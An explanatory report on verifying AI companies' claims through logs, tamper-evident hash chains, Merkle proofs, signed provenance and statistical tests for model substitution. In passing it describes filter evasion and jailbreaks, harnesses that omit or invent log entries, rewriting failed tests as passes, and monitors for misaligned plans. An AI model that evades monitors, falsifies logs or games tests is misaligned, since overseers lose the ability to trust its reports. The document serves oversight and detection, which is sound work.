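# Checking AI companies' claims against technical records instead of their own word

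## Self-attestation, technical traces and the claims they can test

AI companies publish information about what data went into a model, how it scored on tests, which requests it refuses, how many people use it and what has gone wrong. Regulators, customers and the public mostly have to rely on these statements, because the evidence is on the companies' own computers. The alternative is to check the statements against technical records, which are the logs, meter readings, bills and configuration files that systems produce as they run. Other fields already do this. Environmental agencies collect readings from instruments inside smokestacks, and tax offices compare a worker's return with the wages the employer reported. For AI, most methods for making these checks are still proposals.

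A claim about a safety filter illustrates the difficulty. Fable 5 is a general-purpose AI model that the US company Anthropic released in June 2026. Because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, Anthropic screens requests about biology with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model handles the request, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a new version of the filter. In the company's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

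An outsider who reads this has to trust that the test requests were correctly labelled as harmful or benign, and that the classifier tested runs on every route by which customers reach the model and will still be running next month. Some harmful requests got through the test, and "generally" could mean that the classifier blocked 90% of them or 99.9%. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the filter, which also lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic instead attributes the improvement to rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it to separate benign from dangerous questions more finely. This may well be right, but an outsider would need the test requests and the classifier's decisions on them to check.

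A more exact claim still depends largely on the company's word. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new classifier blocked a technique for getting round the model's cybersecurity filter, the subject of an earlier dispute, in over 99% of cases. The post added that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. An outside test is worth more than an internal one, but here the reader learns the result of both from the company. Independent commentary can also depend on what the company publishes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* relies on two of Anthropic's own papers to explain to a general audience how the filters work.

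### The basic terms

A *self-attestation* is a company's claim about its own system or conduct, made without evidence that an outsider can check. The term implies neither honesty nor dishonesty, and many self-attestations are accurate.

A *technical trace* is a record produced by a system as it runs or as engineers build it, such as a log entry, a meter reading or a billing record. For the biology filter, a useful trace would have one line per request, giving the time, the classifier's score, the threshold in force and the model that answered. *Telemetry* means measurements that a running system automatically sends to a collector, such as the number of requests per hour or how often the filter fires. It is easy to share and discloses little about individual users, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the filter was right about any one request.

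An *integration record* documents how an AI system connects to other software: the model version, access keys, permissions, tools the model can use, and the customer's own logs of its calls to the model. A hospital that uses Fable 5 through its own software can keep its own record of what it sent and received, regardless of what Anthropic keeps.

The *developer* builds the model and the *deployer* uses it in a product or service. Anthropic is both when it offers Fable 5 in its own app, while the hospital in the example is only a deployer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends an existing model's capabilities, for instance by further training. The distinction affects who holds the evidence, because a deployer may add a filter, change the instructions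 or connect a tool without the developer having any record of it.

An *overseer* is anyone outside the company with a mandate to check its claims: a regulator, an appointed auditor, a court-appointed monitor or a contract partner. Journalists and ordinary users have no such mandate and have to work from what the company publishes.

### How much of the published material an outsider can check

Much of that material appears in model cards and system cards, which are technical reports on a system's development, testing and use. At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, two researchers presented counts of how many claims in such documents hold up to scrutiny.

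In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule scored 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) on a three-point scale aligned with the OECD's work. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public programme that runs language models through standard tests. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule also redrew the sample repeatedly at random to test how much the overall figure depended on the claims chosen, and the well-supported share stayed between 33.5% and 42.8%.

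The scale measures how well a claim is supported, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. The sample also includes more than companies' statements about themselves, since anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face and the HELM reports come from an outside evaluator at Stanford University. The figures therefore describe public AI documentation in general better than the largest companies' documentation.

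In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter standard to a smaller sample of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, passed. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or readers lacked access to the setting in which the company ran the test. Clearer writing would fix the first two problems, but fixing the third requires someone to give readers access to the records.

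Close reading of the documents can also find gaps of this kind. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the Fable 5 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It sought to assess how transparent and verifiable the documentation is, and did not evaluate the models themselves. A review like that can show that a claim lacks support, but not whether the claim is true.

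### Turning a claim into a test

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends that policymakers assessing claims based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Anyone checking a claim against records needs to ask the same questions, and also who wrote the records. The procedure has five steps.

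1. State the claim precisely: which system and version, over what period, in what quantity, and what counts as an instance.
2. Derive what the records would show if the claim were true and what they would show if it were false. Where both cases predict the same records, those records cannot test the claim.
3. Find out who holds the records, and whether the company could have altered them alone.
4. Set a tolerance, meaning the largest gap between claim and record that the overseer will put down to chance or measurement error. It is best to fix this before anyone sees the data, since afterwards both sides have a reason to move it.
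5. Compare, and explain what does not fit. When two parties kept separate records of the same event, comparing them and accounting for every difference is called *reconciliation*.

With the biology filter, the trouble starts at the first step, because "generally" and "harmful" need replacing. A testable version might read: from 7 August to 6 September 2026, on every route by which customers reach Fable 5, the filter diverted at least 95% of the requests that meet a written definition of harmful or dual-use biology. (The 95% is an illustration and not Anthropic's figure.)

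If that is true, the log should contain one filter decision for every request the model served, the total should match the number of requests billed, and the settings history should show no unexplained loosening during the month. If it is false, what the records show depends on what went wrong. If the filter was off on one route, requests on that route will have no decision logged. If someone loosened the filter, the settings history will show a dated change. But if the classifier failed to recognise a dangerous request, the entry will look just like one for a harmless request, so the filter's own log fails at step two even if it is complete and nobody has falsified it.

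The overseer therefore needs requests that it knows to be dangerous or harmless without relying on the filter. It could have experts relabel a sample of real traffic that the filter let through, but dangerous requests are so rare that a sample of ordinary size would probably contain none. It takes less effort for the overseer to write test requests that fit the agreed definition and send them through ordinary customer accounts. It then has its own record of what it sent, when it sent it, and which model answered.

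Suppose the overseer sends 200 test requests that the filter should divert. A filter that diverts exactly 95% would miss 10 on average. If the overseer tolerates up to 15 misses, such a filter would wrongly fail the test about 4% of the time. A filter that diverts only 90% would miss about 20 and fail about 86% of the time, and one that diverts 85% would fail more than 99% of the time. Tolerating fewer misses would catch more weak filters but also fail more good ones.

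The overseer counts the requests the filter missed and checks the company's log for all 200 of its requests. If any are absent or logged with a different outcome from the one the overseer saw, the log is incomplete or wrong, which is a serious finding even when the filter performs well. The test doesn't show how the filter handles requests unlike those 200. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a test using only plainly worded requests would overstate the filter's performance.

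Anthropic's claim of 85% fewer fallbacks refers to its testing, so the drop in live traffic may differ. The claim looks easier to check because the log records each fallback and the user sees it, but people who had stopped asking Fable 5 about biology may start again after the update. Fallbacks would then fall by less than 85% even though the claim is accurate. The fair check is to run the same requests through the old and new classifiers.

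The gap between tests and live service also appears in other companies' documents. In its system card for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cautions that the error rates in a set of deliberately hard mental-health tests are "not representative of average production traffic". The same card contains a useful example of how to set a tolerance for forecasts. To forecast misbehaviour, OpenAI takes the opening parts of real conversations with an older model and has the new model continue them. When it ran this simulation on the older model, whose real rates it already knew, the simulated rates were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. A forecast of 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations would therefore be compatible with an observed 7 or 15. However, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for the previous model, because it had since changed the simulation method. An overseer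 who wants to hold a company to a forecast has to make sure that the company keeps the same method of measurement until the forecast can be checked.

### Which records bear on which claims

Two recent works list the evidence that an auditor of an AI company might ask for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is written for auditors whom the company employs or hires and who report to its board. Its evidence table lists 13 items by phase, from governance through data, development and testing to monitoring after release, with an example test for each. In one test, the auditor verifies cryptographically that the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in service are the ones that went through safety evaluation. In another, the auditor uses the logs of content filtered out of the training data to confirm that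 the filters caught known categories of harmful material. The auditor also uses security logs to investigate attacks that the system detected and blocked, and incident reports to check whether each incident led to an appropriate response, such as a model update or a stronger control.

Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types. Structural information includes charters and board minutes. Procedural information describes how staff and systems are supposed to carry out the policies. Operational information, such as incident records and interviews, covers what people did in practice, and technical information includes logs, weights and test outputs. An auditor who sees only structural and procedural information can judge whether a control is well designed, but needs operational and technical information to judge whether it works. Only five of the 13 items in the table are technical,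 and companies have the strongest security reasons to withhold those five.

The access list in Brundage and colleagues is longer and less selective. It includes system logs, monitoring dashboards, full evaluation records (prompts, scoring rules and output logs), and compute accounting records, which let an auditor check the computing power a company declared against the power it logged. It also includes signed statements by management, which are a more formal kind of self-attestation, and complaints from users and letters from outside researchers, which originate outside the company's control. A long list of access rights can therefore contain little independent evidence, so it helps to ask who could change each record.

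| Type of claim | Traces that bear on it | Who holds them | Could the company alter them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (data, computing power) | Data lineage and filtering logs; history of code changes; compute accounting; data-centre bills | Developer; cloud or data-centre provider for its own bills | Its own logs, yes. A provider's bills, no, unless the developer owns the data centre |
| Test results | Prompts, raw outputs, scoring rules, run logs | Developer; outside evaluator, if there was one | Yes, apart from the evaluator's copy |
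| Model in service | Fingerprints of the tested and deployed weights; settings history; version labels in customers' call logs | Developer; deployers and customers | Its own records, yes. Customers' stored logs, no, but the developer supplies the version label they contain |
| Safeguards | Filter decisions, thresholds and alerts; an overseer's list of test requests | Whoever runs the filter; the overseer | The filter log, yes. The overseer's list, no |
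| Incidents | Incident reports, security logs, internal messages; complaints and researchers' letters | Developer or deployer; the people who complained or wrote | Internal records, yes. The senders' copies, no |
| Extent of use | Request counts and active access keys; invoices, payments and customers' call logs | Developer; customers, resellers and banks | The counts, yes. The other parties' copies, no |

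Every type of claim in the table has at least one trace that the company could alter on its own, usually the most detailed one. Records held by other parties are harder to falsify but less detailed. For example, a data-centre bill shows how much computing power a developer bought, but not what it trained.

The row on the model in service shows that a record held by someone other than the developer is not necessarily independent of the developer. A customer's log may accurately preserve the version label returned with every reply, and the developer cannot change that log, but the developer's own software wrote the label. If the label was wrong, thousands of customers' logs will contain the same error.

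Claims about training data are probably the hardest to test from outside. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer agencies mostly lack the expertise to check them, and that significant technical barriers still prevent anyone from verifying them through access to the model. It recommends that lawmakers not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create processes to support verification.

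### Error, drift and deceit

A claim can be wrong because the company made an honest mistake, because the system changed after an accurate check, or because the company meant to mislead. An overseer usually does not know in advance which applies, and records that would reveal one of these problems may be useless for detecting another.

Honest mistakes in companies' claims are common. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected one in the system card for Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5. The card had described a change in the grading of one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. Anyone who compared the description with the run logs would presumably have found the mistake. For errors like this, the company's own records are good evidence, because nobody had a motive to doctor them.

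Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes around a model that leave the model untouched. A company may relax a filter threshold, swap in another classifier, connect a new tool, or route some users differently at certain hours, and any of these can alter the risk. Fable 5 went through several such changes within two months of its release. When Anthropic restored access to the model on 1 July, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, it sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but by the August update it was sending them to Opus 5. A careful test of the fallback arrangement at the start of July would therefore have been correct at the time but out of date by the August update. An overseer can detect drift by comparing the date of a check with a complete, dated history of settings.

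Deceit is harder to detect because it can extend to the records. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent a system's performance or overstate their commitment to responsible practice. Restricted outside access, which companies commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, makes this easier. A company prepared to publish a false figure may also be prepared to edit the log behind it. The overseer then has to give more weight to records held by others and to tamper-evident logs, which allow outsiders to detect later changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary audits, at the two lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, may well detect errors but are less likely to detect fraud.

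Treating every claim as a possible fraud would waste effort. Comparing a company's statements with its own logs takes relatively little work and should catch many mistakes and much of the drift between what the company says and what it does. More demanding defences make most sense where a false claim would benefit the company and have grave consequences. Claims about a filter against biological weapons meet at least the second condition.

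### Claims that something did not happen

When a company claims that something happened, such as "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release", a dated set of test logs is strong evidence, and the overseer can ignore the millions of other records the company keeps. A claim that something did not happen, such as "Nobody has got round the filter", is harder to check because no single record can prove it. The overseer has to check every place where a breach would have left a trace, and also needs some reason to believe that a breach would have left one.

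Careful companies word such claims as reports of a search. In its system card for the successor model Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". (A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards.) The sentence is true if the company looked and found nothing, however briefly it looked. To judge how much weight the claim deserves, an overseer would want to know who searched, for how long, with what access and how they defined "critical". The revision notes to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise state that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

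A company that reports "no incidents" tells the overseer very little unless it also gives its monitor's coverage, the share *c* of traffic monitored, and its *detection rate*, the share *d* of violations in that traffic that the monitor catches. If *K* violations occur independently of one another, the chance that the monitor reports none of them is (1 − *cd*)^*K*. With five violations, a monitor that covers half the traffic and catches 60% of the violations there would miss all five about 17% of the time. With full coverage and a 95% detection rate, that chance falls below one in a million.

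A company can measure its monitor's detection rate by feeding it made-up violations. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI observed no level 4 cases in internal use, and the only events that had ever triggered that level were synthetic ones staged to validate the monitor. The staged events give some reason to believe that no level 4 behaviour occurred, but how strong a reason depends on how closely they resemble what a misaligned model would actually do.

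It is harder to confirm that the company has told the auditor about every relevant system, training run and decision process, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. They suggest compute accounting to reveal models the auditor never saw, random sampling of logs, systematic comparison of public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

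Records can also disappear without anyone intending it. Gomez and colleagues include an invented audit finding in which routine deletion removed key data before the investigation started, leaving too little of the conversations in a company's incident logs to reconstruct what had gone wrong. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Under such a rule, a statement in December that nothing went wrong in the spring would rest on whatever staff wrote down at the time, because the conversations an overseer would need to check it would be gone.

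## Keeping logs complete and unaltered

Even if nobody has deleted entries from a log, the software may have failed to record an event or recorded it falsely, or someone may have edited an entry before the overseer saw it. A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It is *complete* if it contains an entry for every event it should cover, and its entries are *true* if they were correct when written. Cryptography can provide very strong evidence of integrity, but a log that passes this check can still be incomplete or false.

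### From the event to the overseer

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case about an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. A firm lets its agent summarise documents and email them, and claims that no email goes to an outsider without a person's approval. In March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The log entry records the agent's version, the user's account, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the time, and a confirmation entered in the chat window under that account.

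A log contains only what the software writes to it. Agents run inside a *harness*, a program that passes the model's instructions to other software and also writes the log, and a harness can lose events. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released, and on 19 of 28 runs its log lacked instructions that the model had given. For example, when the model sent several instructions at once, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single instruction, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. A dishonest operator can leave out events on purpose by switching off logging for one tool, or can have the software record a confirmation that nobody gave.

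The software then adds the time, usually from its own machine's clock. An operator who controls that clock can set it back so that an approval given after the email appears to come before it. An outside time-stamping service can sign the entry's fingerprint together with the time on the service's own clock. This proves the entry existed by that time, so the operator cannot backdate it, but the operator may still have written it long after the event.

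Log entries can vanish by accident in storage. In Zhao's case, a migration loses an hour of approval records, so no one can tell whether a person had approved one of the emails. Emissions regulators have a rule that counts missing readings against the plant. Anyone with administrator rights can also edit or delete entries. The operator may hold the log for months, moving it through backups and exports, before an overseer asks for it. A system that accepts only additions offers some protection, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that the overseer still has to trust the operator if the operator runs that system.

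The operator chooses what to disclose. An employee may pick the wrong dates or export a spreadsheet that leaves out some fields, and a dishonest operator may supply an edited copy.

### Hash chains and the need for an outside copy

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct two files that share one. In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

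h_i = H(h_{i−1}, record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the *i*-th entry, and h_i is its fingerprint. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch at entry 500.

The operator can recompute the chain too. After editing entry 500, it can almost instantly produce a valid chain by generating new fingerprints for entries 500 to 1,000. It can also cut off the last 100 entries, because the first 900 form a valid chain by themselves. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere would expose a rewrite of the whole log.

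The operator therefore has to send the latest fingerprint often to an outsider, who keeps it. Sending one every minute instead of every midnight cuts the time the operator has to rewrite entries undetected from up to a day to up to a minute. One fingerprint a minute comes to only 46 kilobytes a day, and the outsider does not need to see the entries.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Checking one entry against the end of a hash chain requires all the later entries, most of which may be confidential and irrelevant. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, combines the eight fingerprints in pairs to get four, combines those to get two, and combines those to get one, the *root*, which it gives to the overseer. To prove later that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the overseer that entry and three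 fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1–2 together, and one for entries 5–8 together. The overseer hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three fingerprints in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root.

Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so proving that one entry is among about a million (2^20) takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. An overseer that had sent 200 test requests through a company's safety filter could ask for proof that each one was logged. The fingerprints would total about 128 kilobytes, and the overseer would not see anyone else's requests.

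The tree can also show that the operator has only added to the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The new root combines the old root with a single fingerprint for the three new entries. An overseer who kept the old root needs only that extra fingerprint to confirm that the first four are unchanged.

### Public logs for web certificates

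Laurie and colleagues developed their design for use with web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. The internet company Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the idea to a 2011 break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, in which attackers used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

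Before issuing a certificate, an authority now sends a preliminary version to several public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, Chrome and Safari require at least two receipts. Those browsers reject certificates from an authority that skips the logs, which gives authorities a reason to log every certificate that hashing alone could not provide. A log's operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but they can detect this by comparing the roots they received.

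Somebody also has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina had put them in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs such logs and sells alerts based on them, did not notice until outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's alert system ignored certificates for numerical addresses, and the company had not switched on alerts for all its domains because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. It called the detection lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most software that would rely on them does not require a receipt from a log.

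The logs can also be faulty. In July 2025 an outside monitor found data missing from a new Cloudflare log. Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept that log and its sister logs, as Valenta announced in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025).

An AI company could not publish its logs in this way because they contain customers' work, but it could publish the roots. It could also send a signed receipt with every reply, and the customer could later use the receipt to demand proof that the reply is in the log. However, no widely used program rejects AI replies that lack a receipt, as browsers do with website certificates.

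### Signed build and release records

Similar methods can document where a model came from. A *digital signature* lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. Two tools from ordinary software make signatures practical. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step in producing the software signs a record of it, so the recipient can check that the file came out of the expected steps (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a permanent key. A publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the signature then goes into a public log (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026).

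*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using both for AI models. The developer would sign statements about the training data, code, settings and computing environment, and tie them to the fingerprint of the finished model. Before a deployer used the model, a gate would check the signatures, scan the files, and allow, quarantine or block them. In the paper's example, a model has no signer and uses a format that can run hidden code when loaded, so the gate quarantines it. This is a position paper with a plan for tests but no results yet. The chip maker NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that server operators still have to set up the check on downloads by hand.

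A signature on the original model may also do little to verify the copy in use. Many people run *quantized* models, compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits and usually come from a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded the full software environment that an outsider would need to recreate the copy from the original and compare the two. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on one common type of processor, which showed that those seven were faithful copies.

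A developer can sign false claims about its training data, so a signature doesn't prove that they are true. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating a signed build record as proof that a system is safe or that a person authorised it.

### Finding what the log leaves out

In Zhao's case, the agent's log for March has a valid hash chain and valid signatures, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have left one out of the log, or a person may have used the account.

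Zhao proves that inspecting the agent's log alone cannot establish whether it is complete. If the agent sent three approved emails in March and logged them, its log would be the same as if it had also sent a fourth without approval and not logged it. Any rule based only on the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that stores agents' fingerprints on a blockchain, accordingly lists completeness as something it does not attempt.

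Sequence numbers help a little, because deleting entry 57 leaves a gap between 56 and 58. But when the logging software assigns the numbers as it writes, an event it never records leaves no gap. The numbers are more useful if someone else assigns them before the log entry exists. If the gateway had numbered the agent's emails 1 to 4 and the log contained only 1, 2 and 4, the overseer would know to ask about email 3.

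Comparing a log with a record that somebody else keeps is the more powerful check. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log on 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model on 14 and inventing a sentence on the other 14. The harness's hash chain still verified every time. They detected all 28 falsifications by comparing the log with a second one, kept by a separate program that recorded the traffic between harness and model. In a harder test, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, human readers worked without the second log and judged by majority in groups of three. They detected only 37% of the alterations.

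The tasks in these experiments lasted at most seven minutes, and the results assume that the operator does not tamper with the second log. To guard against tampering, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched. This works well for checking a deployer that uses another company's model. If the model's developer also runs the agent, it holds all the copies, so the overseer needs a record from somebody else. Few operators are likely to have such a record by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

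### Whether the entry was right

Two logs can match and both be wrong. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a program change failed software tests into passes before the results reached either the model or the harness's log, so the log of traffic to the model contained the same false results. The second log also recorded the code that the test program itself returned on finishing, which signals success or failure. This code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. It helped because it was recorded closer to the event, and a stronger seal on the false entry would have made no difference.

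The entry for the press email has a related problem. Someone may have clicked to confirm, as the entry says, but the firm's policy requires a prior approval, recorded on a separate server, that names the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such approval, so if its log is complete, the firm's claim is false. Even a recorded approval would not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

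### What agents should log

An agent can send messages, move money and hand work to other agents, so its log needs more than the text of a conversation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. Each entry identifies the agent, its version and the session, and gives the type of action, the outcome, the time and the previous entry's fingerprint. It also states whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, the software would have to write one entry before the agent sends a message or makes a payment and another with the result, because a refusal logged only afterwards does not prove that any check blocked the agent.

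To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores a fingerprint of the details passed to a tool instead of the details themselves. From the log alone, an overseer could see that the agent used the email tool but not whom it wrote to. Zhao finds a similar gap in AIMS, a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. Zhao recommends that approvals cover those exact details, and that every deployment have a named second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action.

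The formal standards are not settled either. In September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, was at the final-draft stage, and the European draft EN 18229-1, meant to support the logging duty in the EU AI Act, was awaiting approval. The German standards organisation VDE lists the European draft's topics, which include how to identify the events worth logging and how to monitor a system after its release. Sharif's format is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted, and in it Sharif wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes.

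### The cost of keeping logs, and erasing them

Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for at least 12 months and others for six, with a normal limit of 64 kilobytes per entry. If agents take a million actions a day and log each one twice, the logs take up about 1.5 terabytes a year at 2 kilobytes an entry, and about 47 terabytes at the full 64 kilobytes. A second log adds to this. The one Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

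Making a large log available to outsiders can cost more than storing it. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt spent nearly seven figures a year running its older public logs, largely because they used big databases that readers regularly overloaded. It has replaced them with logs made of plain files, which are much cheaper to copy. The new logs also add a certificate before issuing its receipt, whereas the old ones issued the receipt first and promised to add the certificate within 24 hours.

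Privacy law may require an operator to erase personal data before the retention period ends, and erasing an entry would normally break the hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a marker that keeps the original fingerprint and the reason for deletion, and having the checking software accept the break. *aiAuthZ* avoids the break by including only a fingerprint of the sensitive content in the chain, so the chain still verifies after the operator deletes the content. The deletion becomes a new entry. An operator could abuse either method to destroy evidence, but the deletion would leave a dated trace. If a customer had kept a copy of the conversation, the overseer could also check that copy against the fingerprint.

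Keeping the fingerprint carries some privacy risk. Short or predictable content can be recovered from it by guessing, although Sharif asserts that nobody can recover the content. For example, someone who suspects that a fingerprint belongs to a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the content before hashing and to delete that value along with the content. The overseer could then match the customer's copy to the log only if the customer had also kept the random value.

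## Checking that the model tested is the model in service

A safety test describes the model that the testers ran, with the settings it had that day. If the company then serves a different model, or the same one with different instructions, the result may not apply to what the public uses. Large models are expensive to run, which gives companies an ordinary reason to switch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how a provider could charge for a model with 405 billion weights but answer with one of 70 billion, or with a quantized (compressed) copy of the larger model. The provider could also divert requests to another version when the advertised one is busy. They call this *model substitution*.

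The service can also go wrong by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept the company's software from choosing the most likely next word. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the software that runs the model, so checking the weights' fingerprint would probably not have revealed it.

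Configuration drift, which includes looser filters, different routing, new tools and new system prompts, causes the same problem. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and changing it can change which requests the model refuses. Drift can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also want automated monitoring of the live service to detect when that happens. A finding about Fable 5's biology filter might name the classifier version, the threshold and the fallback model, and would lapse if any of them changed.

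### Comparing outputs

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, models often named their family and developer but gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Other companies' models also misidentified themselves when given a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, the model family that Meta offers for download. The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise each model's style of writing, but these distinguished eight compressed models from the originals with only 48% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance.

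Statistical tests can do better. A language model picks each *token*, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, so the same prompt produces different replies and one reply proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed collecting many replies from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their measure, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), depends on how much the replies resemble one another. The tester scores each pair of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the service runs the right model, its replies should resemble the trusted ones as closely as the trusted ones resemble each other. In symbols:

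MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

P is the trusted model, Q is the service, x and x′ are two replies from P, y and y′ are two replies from Q, k is the similarity score, and E is the average over pairs. Suppose that, on average, two trusted replies agree at 6 of 50 positions, two replies from the service also agree at 6, and a trusted reply and one from the service agree at 5. The result is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2, whereas identical models would give about zero.

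Two sets of replies from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference, repeating this, for example, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a difference at least as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the models differ. With this threshold, the tester will wrongly accuse about 5% of honest providers.

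Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. It detected compression and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. In a harder version that compared letters instead of tokens, it detected every swap for a different model, except swaps between some Llama models, where it detected about three in four.

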